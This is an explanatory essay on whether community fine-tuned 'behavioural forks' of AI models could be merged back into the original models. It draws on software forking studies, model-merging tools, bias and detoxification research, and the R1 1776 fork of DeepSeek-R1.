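# Merging community-maintained behavioural forks of AI models back upstream

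## What a behavioural fork is and what merging it back would mean

A behavioural fork is a copy of an AI model, fine-tuned to change how it behaves and maintained by someone other than the model's maker. The word "fork" comes from software, where it means a copy of a project's code. Programmers make a social fork to contribute changes to the original project, while a hard fork is a copy that its owners develop separately. The upstream is the original project and the people who maintain it. Merging back means adding a fork's changes to the upstream version. Programmers routinely do this with code, but there is no settled way to do it with AI models.

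In a hypothetical case, the speakers of a dialect find that a widely used model rates their ordinary speech as toxic. It scores a greeting between friends as an insult, and a forum that screens posts with the model hides theirs more often than other people's. When asked to tidy up a letter in the dialect, the model refuses or rewrites it in the standard language. Anyone can download the model, so a few speakers collect several thousand posts, label them as their community would read them, and train a copy on them. The copy works better for them, but it helps only those who install it. The forum still runs the original, so they would like the change merged upstream.

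They downloaded a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The version they started from is called the base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. An adapter is a small set of parameters added to the model. Training only the adapter and leaving the original weights fixed takes less computation, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common kind. Safety training makes a model decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output. The dialect speakers' trouble may well start with safety training. If so, their fix is delicate, because the same weights may produce both the behaviour they want to remove and refusals that nobody wants to lose.

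A behavioural fork requires an open-weight model, one whose weights outsiders can download and alter. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives access only through a service. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

### How software takes a change back

Nearly all professional programmers use Git, a version control system that keeps a project's history as a series of snapshots. A contributor copies the project, edits the copy (the fork), and proposes the edits to the maintainers of the original (the upstream) in a pull request. To combine the two versions, Git finds the last snapshot they share, called their common ancestor, and compares each version with it line by line. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (Shen, Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2021) explains that if only one side has changed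 a line, Git keeps that change, and if both have changed it differently, Git reports a conflict. Suppose the ancestor has a loop that runs 10 times, the upstream has since cut it to 5, and the fork has raised it to 20. Git cannot resolve this, so someone has to read the two lines, work out what each was for, and decide.

A merge without any such conflict can still go wrong. If one side renames a component while the other adds a new reference to the old name on a different line, Git combines the edits silently and the program no longer compiles. In other cases, the merged program compiles but misbehaves. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example based on the Java project Jsoup, in which two edits on separate lines merge cleanly and then interfere with each other. A test that inspects the contents of the affected text field would expose the problem. Shen and colleagues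 treat two changes as conflicting if each version passes its own tests and the merged version fails. They examined 100 conflicts that broke compilation and four that changed behaviour. Developers could not resolve any of them by simply combining the two sides' edits and had to write further ones.

Even if a change passes the tests, a maintainer still has to want it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) reports that, besides technical correctness, maintainers weigh whether a contribution suits the project's conventions and design, who sent it, and how that person has behaved before. Maintainers have little time for this, and it is shrinking. Across 10,000 popular repositories, Raskin and colleagues found 342 pull requests opened in May 2026 that maintainers had marked as low-value AI output, up from 13 in September 2025.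 A quarter of all the marked requests in their data went to Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used library for running and fine-tuning models.

### Raffel's proposal

The computer scientist Colin Raffel has argued that models should have a routine like this too. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023), he observed that developers release a pretrained model and then never update it, whatever faults its users find. He pointed out that if Python had stayed frozen at its first release, it would lack thousands of bug fixes from its community. He also objects to who holds power over models. In a workshop abstract, *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, he and Kandpal wrote that well-resourced groups "unilaterally decide" how to build, train and release a model. Raffel's 2023 article names four things that community development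 would need: updates small enough to send easily, a way to merge them, tests, and a system of version numbers.

Keeping updates small is the problem closest to being solved. Ordinary training changes every weight at every step, so a patch is as large as the model itself. Adapters such as LoRA avoid this. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) presents an extension of Git for tracking models. Storing a LoRA update to the language model T0 3B took 0.27 gigabytes, compared with 11.4 for a full copy. An update from fine-tuning all the weights took 10.6 gigabytes, so the saving depends on how the contributor trained the fork.

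To merge two versions of a model, Git-Theta loads both along with their common ancestor, as Git does with code. Where both versions have changed the same block of weights, the user can keep either version's values, restore the ancestor's, or take the average. These conflicts are harder to resolve than conflicts in code, where most lines are the same on both sides and a person can read the ones that clash. If two groups have each fine-tuned all of a model's weights, they have changed nearly every block, and nobody can tell from the numbers what a change was for. Averaging has no counterpart in code, but it often works with weights, for reasons to do with the arithmetic of task vectors (the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's).

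Kandpal and colleagues merged two fine-tuned branches by averaging, and the model's score on one branch's task went up. That was a favourable case, though, since both branches had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The dialect speakers want to overturn a judgement that the upstream model makes. I think *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs*, an undated essay, describes the difficulty well when it argues that, with adapters, it is fairly easy to find where two changes overlap but not to decide what should happen there.

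Raffel's third need, testing, is expensive. The usual way to judge a pretrained model is to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks and measure each result, and doing that for every proposed change could cost more than the changes are worth. For the fourth, version numbers, he suggests following the convention used for software. A patch release would change some of the weights, with a guarantee that performance wouldn't drop significantly on the tasks the model supports. A minor release might change the model's architecture but keep most of its parameters, and a major release could replace the model entirely.

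The dialect fix would be a patch release, and its maintainers would have to stand behind the guarantee that comes with one. Git's *Advanced Merging* points out that the owner of a long-lived branch can merge often and solve small conflicts as they arise, instead of one enormous conflict at the end. That works only while the two versions descend from the same ancestor. Once the upstream team trains a new model from scratch, as in a major release, the fork's weights have nothing to merge into.

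### Acceptable, but not correct

Raffel takes from the software engineer Christian Kästner a more basic difficulty than the resources testing requires, which is that an evaluator can judge whether a model is acceptable but not whether it is correct. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) explains the difference with a function that returns the day after a given date. The function has a specification, so a single wrong date is a bug. Developers have no such specification for a model that looks for cancer in medical images, because they use machine learning when they cannot write down the rule. They therefore judge whether the model is good enough for its use and do not reject it over one wrong prediction.

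Dialect speakers cannot prove that the upstream model is broken by showing a maintainer ten bad ratings, since everyone expects some errors, and the maintainer cannot prove that their fix is wrong that way either. An average score will not help much. Suppose the dialect makes up 1 percent of the test posts, and the fix cuts the error rate on those posts from 40 percent to 10. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which a maintainer could easily take for noise, and a loss of half a point elsewhere would outweigh it.

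Kästner describes two remedies. One is to report accuracy separately for chosen subsets of the test data, such as posts in the dialect. The other is to test a relation between outputs, which requires no agreed label for any single post. If *f* is the model's toxicity rating and *d* rewrites a sentence in the dialect without changing its meaning, the speakers could ask that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*d*(*x*)) for every sentence *x*.

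Kästner gives the same form of test for a credit model whose rating should not change with the applicant's gender. Such a test is a partial specification, and a group that sends one with its fix gives the maintainer something definite to check. The test does not remove the disagreement, because someone must still judge that the two sentences mean the same and deserve the same rating, and a maintainer who disagrees with that judgement will also doubt the test. A model could also pass the test by rating everything as harmless.

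### Three routes back

The speakers could send their change upstream as weights, as training data, or as a separate module.

Sending weights is the most literal kind of merge. The upstream team combines the fork's weights with its own and releases the result without further training. Outsiders can offer this only for an open-weight model, because they need the base weights to make a compatible fork. The fork must also share earlier training with the upstream model. *Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, shows that averaging weights tends to work for models that do and fails for models that different teams trained independently. A closed model's maker can merge weights in-house. The tutorial cites Command A, for which Cohere merged models it had trained for different tasks and languages. Cohere controlled every part of that merge, so its task was much easier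 than that of a maintainer who receives a stranger's weights.

With training data, the speakers give the upstream team their labelled posts to include the next time it trains. This route does not need open weights, so the maker of a closed model could use it too. InstructLab, an open-source project, took contributions in roughly this form. Unlike a set of weights, the posts are as usable for next year's release as for this one. But the speakers give up control, because the upstream team decides how much their posts count relative to the rest of the training set, and a later stage of safety training may undo the effect. Their fork remains useful as evidence that training on these posts changes the behaviour.

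A separate module leaves the upstream weights unchanged. The speakers train an adapter, and the upstream project distributes it with the model for anyone who wants to load it. Results don't change for anyone who doesn't load it, so this is the easiest request for a maintainer to grant. The speakers again need open weights to train the adapter themselves, though a closed model's maker could train one from their data and offer it as an option on its own servers. An adapter is trained for a particular model, and Kandpal and colleagues warn that using it with the wrong one can give poor performance, so each new release may need a new adapter. A more basic objection for the dialect speakers is that the forum chooses which model screens their posts, so the adapter doesn't help them unless the forum loads it.

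### What the evidence can show

No single study shows whether a fix made in a community fork could be merged upstream and last there. Records of software forks cover many projects over many years, and can show how often outside changes return and what maintainers do with them. Because those records concern code that people can read, they are better evidence about maintainers than about model weights. The mathematics of weight merging can show when two changes combine without interfering with each other, but not whether a real fork meets those conditions.

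Controlled experiments come closer, since a researcher who knows both parent models can measure what the merged one has kept. Most of these measurements use standard benchmarks, which may not test the behaviour a community complained about. Audits of public models examine the forks people download, including what has happened to their safety training, but an auditor who did not train a model can seldom tell which step caused a fault. Provenance records of a fork's base model, data and licence can show whether a common ancestor exists and whether the upstream team may lawfully use the change. Only case reports from projects that invited community changes show maintainers deciding whether to merge a change when their own release is at stake, and few such reports exist.

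## How often software forks merge back

Hard forks rarely merge back. Robles and González-Barahona (2012) traced 220 of them in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* and found seven merges. Researchers have since found thousands more hard forks on GitHub, about 6 percent of which had sent any changes back. Even social forks, which developers usually make to contribute, return nothing about half the time.

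### Five ways a hard fork can end

A fork has five possible outcomes: both projects continue, only the original ends, only the fork ends, both end, or the two merge. Robles and González-Barahona took four of these from Wheeler's *Why Open Source Software / Free Software (OSS/FS)?* (2002) and added the one in which both projects end.

| Outcome | Forks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects continue | 95 | 43.6% | GNU Emacs and XEmacs |
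| The original ends | 65 | 29.8% | XFree86, replaced by X.Org |
| The fork ends | 30 | 13.8% | PostNuke, forked from PHP-Nuke |
| Both end | 19 | 8.7% | XMMS and Beep Media Player |
| The two merge | 7 | 3.2% | GCC and EGCS |

Two more forks had some other outcome. The published counts omit another two, so the percentages are based on 218 forks. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) cites the same sample but reverses two of the figures, giving the share of originals that ended as the share of forks that ended, and vice versa.

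The classic lasting split began in 1991, when developers at the company Lucid forked the text editor GNU Emacs to make what was later called XEmacs. Robles (2012) reports in *Working dataset for paper*, the case notes behind the sample, that the code soon diverged and the two teams gave up trying to combine it. Hadian, Ghari and colleagues report in *Exploring trends and practices of forks in open-source software repositories* that the two communities never merged again.

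XFree86, which drew the windows on most Linux desktops, changed its licence terms in February 2004. In response, most Linux distributions moved to X.Org, a fork taken from before the change, and most of the developers left for it too. Programmers forked PHP-Nuke, a program for running websites, in 2001 because its developer had ignored the bug fixes they sent him. They stopped supporting their fork, PostNuke, in 2009, and PHP-Nuke outlived it. Beep Media Player began in 2003 as an update of the music player XMMS to a newer graphics toolkit. Its developers dropped it two years later, and XMMS ended in 2007.

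In several of the merges, the upstream project did not fold the fork's changes into its own code. The most famous example is EGCS, which developers forked from GCC, the GNU project's compiler, in 1997 because they were tired of its slow progress. EGCS combined several experimental versions of GCC and advanced so much faster than the original that in April 1999 the Free Software Foundation stopped work on its own version and declared EGCS the official GCC. Robles and González-Barahona found this kind of replacement to be common. Developers told them that integrating changes is hard, so a merger often means dropping one side's code.

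At least one of the logged merges is doubtful. Linux developers forked the GNU C library in 1994 and returned to the original in 1997, once it had overtaken their version. The GNU project took none of their changes, because it is strict about recording copyright and nobody could establish who had written what. Robles logs the case as a merge but remarks that he would rather say the fork died out. Zhou and colleagues count it as a failed fork.

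Other cases are closer to a merge in the ordinary sense. Zhou and colleagues cite io.js, a fork of Node.js (a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser) that developers made in a dispute over the project's governance. They merged their changes back after settling the dispute. Developers forked the window manager Compiz to create Beryl in September 2006, when a team at Novell refused their changes, and the two sides reunited the following March. ESP Ghostscript is perhaps the best match for a behavioural fork with modest aims. Its developers adapted the document interpreter Ghostscript to work better with a particular printing system, and the main project absorbed their version after six years.

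These percentages cover only forks mentioned on Wikipedia. Robles and González-Barahona searched the English edition in August 2011, read about 1,500 pages, and kept every fork they could confirm. Small forks that were quickly abandoned would rarely be mentioned there, so the sample makes survival look more likely than it is. The researchers' definition also biases the sample against merging, because it required a fork to have a new name, its own website and mailing lists, and a developer community separate from the original's. This excludes any group that stayed close to the upstream team.

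Wheeler had expected most forks to die before their originals. In the full sample, twice as many originals as forks ended, but in 44 of the 65 cases where the original ended, developers had forked it because it had already ended or was likely to. Excluding those 44 cases, more forks ended than originals, 30 to 21.

### Fifteen thousand hard forks on GitHub

Zhou and colleagues tried to find hard forks without relying on how well known they were. GitHub calls every copy made with its fork button a fork, whatever its purpose, and by June 2019 it had 47 million of them. Most had no activity after they were created.

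Their classifier worked in two steps. It first picked out any fork that met at least one of five conditions:

- its description included the phrase "fork of";
- people other than its owner had sent it at least three pull requests;
- it had at least 100 commits (recorded sets of edits) of its own;
- its commits spanned more than a year;
- its owner had given it a clearly different name.

This produced 63,314 candidates. The classifier then removed coursework and document collections, forks that fewer than three users had starred, and forks whose owners had done much of the upstream project's work. It also removed forks that had merged 30 percent or more of their commits upstream, because the researchers considered these social forks. That left 15,306 hard forks. The researchers checked 300 of them by hand and rejected 14, so about 95 percent were probably classified correctly.

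It is harder to say how many hard forks the classifier missed, because the researchers knew of only three suitable cases to test it on. It found all three. It could not have found forks that GitHub doesn't label as forks. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) gives the example of the Linux kernel, whose developers copy the code with a Git command instead of the fork button, so GitHub has no record of the relationship.

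To see what became of each fork, Zhou and colleagues plotted its commits and the upstream project's on a shared timeline, with arrows showing where code passed between them. They printed 100 of these plots on cards, sorted the cards into groups, wrote rules to recognise each group automatically, and repeated the process until they found no new groups. They ended with 15 patterns, six of which involve some merging into the upstream project. The table below combines these six by how long each side lasted.

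| What happened | Hard forks | Merged anything upstream | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stayed active | 723 | 54 | 7.5% |
| The fork outlived the original | 7,280 | 281 | 3.9% |
| The fork did not outlive the original | 6,251 | 587 | 9.4% |
| The original was already inactive | 1,052 | not broken down | |
| All | 15,306 | 922 | 6.0% |

Zhou and colleagues do not give the total of 922, which is the sum of the counts for the six patterns. It is a rough figure, with errors in both directions. A fork counts if even one of its commits was merged, so the total does not measure how many forks returned the change they were made for. But the classifier had already excluded the forks that returned the most. The method also misses some merges, because a maintainer can squash a contributor's commits into a single new one that no longer matches the originals.

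Code moved from upstream to forks about twice as often as from forks to upstream. Adding up the relevant patterns gives 1,889 forks that took code from upstream after the split. About 16 percent of all hard forks exchanged code in either direction.

Nearly two thirds of the forks that merged something back did not outlive the original. This may be because a fork's owner has less reason to maintain it once the upstream project has accepted the change, in which case some of these "failed" forks succeeded. The timelines can't confirm this because they show when commits stopped but not why.

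Both projects stayed active in only 779 cases, or 5.1 percent. That counts the 723 in the table and 56 in which a dormant original revived. Zhou and colleagues put the share at 8.8 percent, which corresponds to 1,355 forks in their table (their text has 1,157, which does not match), but they include 576 forks of a dead project that stayed dead. Both percentages are far below the 43.6 percent in the Wikipedia sample. Some of the difference must come from how the two studies judged activity, but much of it is probably because the Wikipedia sample covers only well-known forks.

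### Social forks and published variants

The dialect speakers would probably start with a social fork, since they want the upstream model to change. Zhou and colleagues cite research across GitHub which found that around half of forks never return code. They also cite an earlier study of nine popular JavaScript projects, which found that only 14 percent of active forks had got any change merged.

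Not all of those forks are rejected contributions. *What the Fork* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2019) cites a survey of 124 GitHub developers in which 46 percent said they had forked a project to contribute to it, while others wanted a backup. The paper also measured the share of active forks that at least tried to contribute changes back in 1,131 projects. That share ranged from almost none to almost all, so an average across GitHub is a weak guide to any particular project.

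A behavioural fork that people use has more in common with a published variant, meaning an app or package that someone has forked and released alongside the original. In *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems*, Businge, Openja and colleagues (2022) studied 54 pairs of Android apps, 590 pairs of packages for Microsoft's .NET, and 10,357 pairs of JavaScript packages. Both versions in each pair were available from an official store or package service. Among the pairs whose ownership they could check, more than 90 percent had no developers in common.

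The upstream project had merged a pull request from the fork in the ordinary way in 1 Android pair (2 percent), 67 .NET pairs (11 percent) and 724 JavaScript pairs (7 percent). In 4, 16 and 91 pairs respectively, maintainers had cherry-picked from the fork, which means copying a single commit and ignoring the rest. Forks took in upstream changes more often, in a third of the Android pairs, 18 percent of the .NET pairs and 11 percent of the JavaScript pairs, usually by merging directly in Git without a pull request. Businge and colleagues had to assume that every such direct merge ran from the upstream project to the fork, so they may have missed some code that went back.

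They suggest that variants exchange so little because they have diverged to solve different problems. This may be true of the larger forks, but it doesn't fit the medians they report well. The typical JavaScript or .NET variant had only five commits that the original lacked, and the original had three that the variant lacked. Although a commit can be large, most of these forks seem to have stayed separate even when there was very little to merge, which suggests that technical difficulty is not the main obstacle.

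### Why forks stay apart

Robles and González-Barahona found a stated reason for nine out of ten forks in their sample. The most common reason, at 27 percent, was technical, typically a feature that the main developers would not accept. Another 20 percent continued a project that had ended or seemed about to, and 13 percent came from people who wanted the community to have more say. These categories overlap, since disagreements about a feature are often also about who gets to decide.

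For their 2020 study, Zhou and colleagues invited 242 developers and interviewed 18. Nearly all of the 18 owned forks that were still active, so the study includes little from upstream maintainers. More than half of the interviewees had not planned a hard fork, but had made a social fork, run into an obstacle, and carried on alone.

For three of them, the obstacle was that maintainers did not reply. One had opened issues and pull requests and heard nothing until two months later, when the fork was beginning to attract interest. The threat of a fork can get a maintainer to respond after polite requests have failed. Maintainers may leave more requests unanswered now, because they have to deal with a flood of low-value AI-written pull requests that began years after these interviews and that Raskin and colleagues counted in 2026.

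Another three had sent changes that the maintainers rejected, and the usual explanation was that the change was outside the project's scope. The maintainers had a point, because they must keep a feature working after its author leaves, even if only a few people use it. One upstream maintainer made this argument about niche contributions. Accepting everything makes a project hard to maintain and confusing to use, but keeping it narrow drives some people away.

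The chat program Pidgin was forked over a small change to its interface. In 2008 its developers removed users' ability to resize the box they typed in and made the program choose the size. Coding Horror's *Oh Yeah?* recounts that users complained and the developers closed the complaint as "won't fix". A group then released a fork called Funpidgin. The first five features they added were all optional, so Pidgin could have adopted them without affecting anyone who preferred the original behaviour. Robles found no release of the fork after December 2010. Of all the cases here, this is the closest to a behavioural fork, because the program worked as its developers intended and some users disagreed with what they intended.

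Zhou and colleagues suggest that a hard fork can test an unusual change, and that if the fork is abandoned, the maintainers may have been right to leave the change out. That reasoning is weaker when the fork serves a minority, because a small group of dialect speakers, for example, may badly need a fix but have too few volunteers to maintain the fork.

Drift is another reason forks don't merge back, though not the whole explanation. Four of the interviewees hoped to merge eventually, but none had concrete plans. One said his fork had moved so far from the original that he could take only minor improvements from upstream. Another's fork was more than 1,500 commits ahead, but he still found it easy to bring in improvements because the upstream team was careful about what it accepted. Some rival projects also share code for years without reuniting. The developers of Samba-TNG, a fork of the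 file-sharing software Samba, regularly synchronised with the original in the areas where the two teams agreed.

A project's design also seems to affect how much outside work it merges. Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that more modular projects, where people can add a part without editing the core, received more contributions and merged more of them. So did projects that coordinated contributions centrally, although these also had more hard forks. These are correlations, but the interviews suggest why modularity might help. One developer had kept substantial extensions to Marlin, a widely used program for controlling 3D printers, to himself because integrating them would have taken too much work. The developers of a rival program, Smoothieware, had seen Marlin's difficulties and designed theirs around separate modules. However, one Smoothieware contributor complained that the rules for modules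 made some changes impossible.

Separation also delayed a fix for Marlin's users. Ultimaker began as a fork of Marlin and became an independent project with more than 170 forks of its own. Its developers published a fix for a fault that Marlin also had, but the fault remained in Marlin for two more years until Marlin's developers fixed it themselves.

Licences and missing records can prevent forks from merging back even when both sides are willing. The makers of NeoOffice, a Mac version of the office suite OpenOffice.org, would not assign their copyright to Sun Microsystems, which owned the original, so Sun could not use their code. They also said that coordinating took too much time. When Apple forked KHTML, the web engine made by the KDE project, it published its finished releases, as the licence required, but not the individual changes that led to them. According to Robles's notes, a KDE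 developer explained that this made Apple's improvements very hard to merge back.

### When the fork is a model

All these forks stayed separate even though code is about the easiest thing to merge, since a maintainer can read it line by line and test the result before anyone relies on it. Businge and colleagues found two pull requests that a wallet app's maintainers had merged into a development branch. The code failed an automatic build test there and never reached the main branch.

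Fine-tuned weights are more like Apple's releases, a finished product with no list of separate edits. If the dialect speakers' copy has learned to accept friendly greetings but also to let through some real insults, a maintainer may be unable to merge the first change without the second.

The software figures are therefore not an estimate of how often model forks would merge, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Silence and disputes over scope come from limited time and differing priorities, and there is no reason to expect less of either from model maintainers. Drift could be a bigger problem, because a newly trained upstream model shares no weights with the fork, or a smaller one, because the group can send its training data instead of its weights.

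The software records are also based on the assumption that the fork works. Funpidgin's developers could check theirs by dragging the edge of the box and seeing it move. The dialect speakers have trained a model on several thousand posts, but they can't tell from the training alone whether it will treat their speech fairly or has only learned to handle similar posts.

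## Whether local fine-tuning fixes a group's complaint

Fine-tuning on a small set of chosen examples usually moves a model's behaviour in the intended direction. Showing that the change fixed the original complaint is harder, partly because the people who make the change usually also choose the test. The best-documented fork, R1 1776, passed its maker's test, but outsiders who tested it in Chinese or used a compressed version found that much of the old behaviour remained.

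### How detoxifying a model can harm dialect speakers

The dialect speakers are hypothetical, but their complaint has a real counterpart. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of making the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. One fine-tunes the model on harmless text. Two steer the model as it generates each word, one with a toxicity classifier (PPLM) and the other with a second, smaller language model (GeDi). The fourth generates ten outputs and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

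All four made the output less toxic. To see what that cost, the researchers measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* words it is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(word *i* | the words before it) ),

so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure about each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. On harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", it rose by a factor of 4.3.

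The researchers also compared tweets in African American English with equivalents in White-Aligned English. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on the African American English. As they increased GeDi's strength, the perplexity ratio rose to almost 400. Crowdworkers also compared GeDi's continuations of tweets with the original model's. They preferred GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often when the tweet was in African American English.

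Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. All four methods rely on comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse targets minorities, so words for those minorities often appear in toxic comments. A model that learns from these labels to avoid toxicity therefore also learns to avoid the dialect and those words.

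The dialect speakers are relying on better labels, which should help if bad labels are the cause. Xu and colleagues recommend improving the labels but did not test whether that works. Their figures also show that undoing the detoxification would not be enough, because the original model was already three times worse on the speakers' dialect.

### Changing behaviour with chosen examples

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little data. They wrote down how the language model GPT-3 should respond on eight sensitive subjects, including health, relationships and injustice, then fine-tuned it on 80 questions and answers. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics, and the other ten covered subjects that the model had handled badly.

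Human raters scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended positions, without knowing which model had produced each answer. The fine-tuned models scored consistently higher than the originals, and the gain was largest in the biggest model, with 175 billion weights. Control models fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia improved much less, so training on good writing alone does not explain the result. The biggest model also kept its abilities, scoring within 1 percent of the original on 12 of 18 capability tests and within 3 percent on the rest.

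The change seems to have spread beyond the training examples, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among them. Solaiman and Dennison suspect the model was drawing on similar text from its original training. They warn that the method may therefore work less well for cultures that are scarce in that text. This is a problem for the dialect speakers, because 80 examples may bring out what a model has already learned but be too few to teach it a dialect it has rarely seen.

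PALMS also involved a developer fixing its own model. Solaiman and Dennison chose the values themselves, guided by US law and international human rights, though some developers have since consulted the public about which values to use.

To build the *WinoQueer* benchmark, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to LGBTQ+ people, and the other applies it to straight or cisgender people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ+ people, so a model with no overall bias either way scores 50.

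The researchers fine-tuned 16 models, all small by today's standards, on two collections of text, one of about 119,000 news articles on LGBTQ+ issues and the other of 4.3 million tweets found mainly through hashtags. The table gives the models' mean scores and two figures calculated from the results for each model.

| | Original models | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
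| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models scoring below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

After training on tweets, the mean score is close to the even-handed score of 50 only because the models that overshot cancel out those that fell short. Half of the models ended up applying the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. One version of GPT-2 went from 6 points above 50 to 11 below. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that it is not known what a score below 50 means in practice. On average, though, both collections brought the models much closer to 50.

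Fine-tuning reduced stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general much more than stereotypes about nonbinary and asexual people. Felkner and colleagues think balancing the training data by identity would help. They say fine-tuning on tweets worked better than fine-tuning on news because the tweets were in the community's own voice. But the tweets were selected by hashtag, which doesn't show who wrote them, and tweets differ from news articles in many other ways.

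### What community data has added since

More recent studies have looked at whether models can learn the norms of particular communities. *CommunityBench* (2026) tested 17 models on material from 6,919 communities and found that they had a limited ability to model each community's preferences. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning helps more than instructions do.

The researchers took 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums, half from the top 5 percent of their forum by votes and half from below the 70th percentile. They then measured how often a model ranked a popular comment above an unpopular one; guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o, given only a prompt and the comment, scored at most 0.60. Two much smaller open-weight models reached 0.64 and 0.65 after LoRA fine-tuning, and ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned in full, reached 0.74. GPT-4o is now an old model,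 and a current one might do better from a prompt.

Goyal and colleagues also tried ranking comments by how harmless a toxicity detector rated them. This scored 0.45, worse than guessing. Such a detector is therefore a poor guide to what a forum's members value, even if it catches abuse.

ModernBERT averaged 0.74 when the researchers trained a separate copy for each of the 15 forums, and 0.73 when they trained a single copy on all of them. This is encouraging for merging because, if it holds more widely, an upstream model could learn from many communities' data and lose little compared with a fork for each. But these forums weren't particularly at odds with one another, and the test left out comments of middling popularity, which are the hardest to judge. It also measured whether a model recognises what a community likes, which is easier than behaving accordingly.

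A small group may not have the time to label thousands of posts. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) avoids the labelling by using responses that a community has already accepted. In a model's internal representation of text, accepted responses tend to lie close together, while rejected ones fall in sparser regions. The method treats closeness to accepted responses as a sign of approval and trains the model to produce responses close to them. This could backfire for the dialect speakers, because the forum's filter hides their posts more often than other people's. Training on what the forum has accepted could teach the model the bias they want to remove. They would need posts from a source that the filter doesn't cover.

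### R1 1776

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a fork of DeepSeek-R1, which is an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original model either refused to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors or gave the official line.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity's account of its method. Human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. It used this to find 40,000 relevant prompts, only from users who had agreed to let the company train on them. It then fine-tuned the model on these prompts with new answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, finding accurate answers was one of the hardest parts, and Perplexity has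 not disclosed exactly where it got them.

Perplexity tested the fork on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to the model card, *R1 1776*, human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or overly sanitised answers. The company reported that the fork was now unbiased on these subjects and performed "on par" with the original in mathematics and reasoning. But Perplexity made the fork, chose the test and offered the model through its own paid service, and the card gives no results on whether the fine-tuning affected the model's safety training.

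Independent tests support part of the claim. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that the original model censored but that three models from other companies did not treat as harmful. The original answered 97 percent of them with a stock pro-government statement instead of a refusal, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed most of the censorship. R1 1776 neither refused nor gave a stock statement on any of the prompts.

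R1 1776's answers were not always accurate. The researchers also got uncensored answers from the original model and had two AI judges compare the two models on 600 prompts. One judge found the original more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and the other in 62.5 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges also make mistakes, but the result suggests that Perplexity made the model willing to answer but not well informed.

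The repair also worked less well in Chinese. When China Media Project (2025) tried the free version on Perplexity's service in March 2025, most of the English answers had more nuance than the original model's, but the Chinese ones were largely unchanged. The model's answer to a Chinese-language question about Taiwan still called the island "an inalienable part of China since ancient times".

Compression may be partly to blame. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 at full precision and with each weight reduced to 8 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, none of which the full-precision copy refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was running a compressed one on its live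 service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, a month after China Media Project's test. The fork's public page lists 12 compressed versions, and a good result for the original fork does not guarantee a good result for any of them.

A model can also answer every question and keep its slant. China Media Project earlier tested a smaller DeepSeek model that outside programmers had modified and advertised as "uncensored". When asked in English how many Taiwanese people identify as Taiwanese, it said 50 to 60 percent, but suggested that the wording of the surveys might have affected the answers. It gave a percentage without a caveat when asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish.

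Some of this slant may come from the text a model first learns from. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* on how Chinese propaganda gets into training data, and concludes that the effects may extend to models built outside China. If the slant does come partly from training data, a fork has to counteract a large body of text as well as a censoring step added later, and 40,000 prompts may not be enough.

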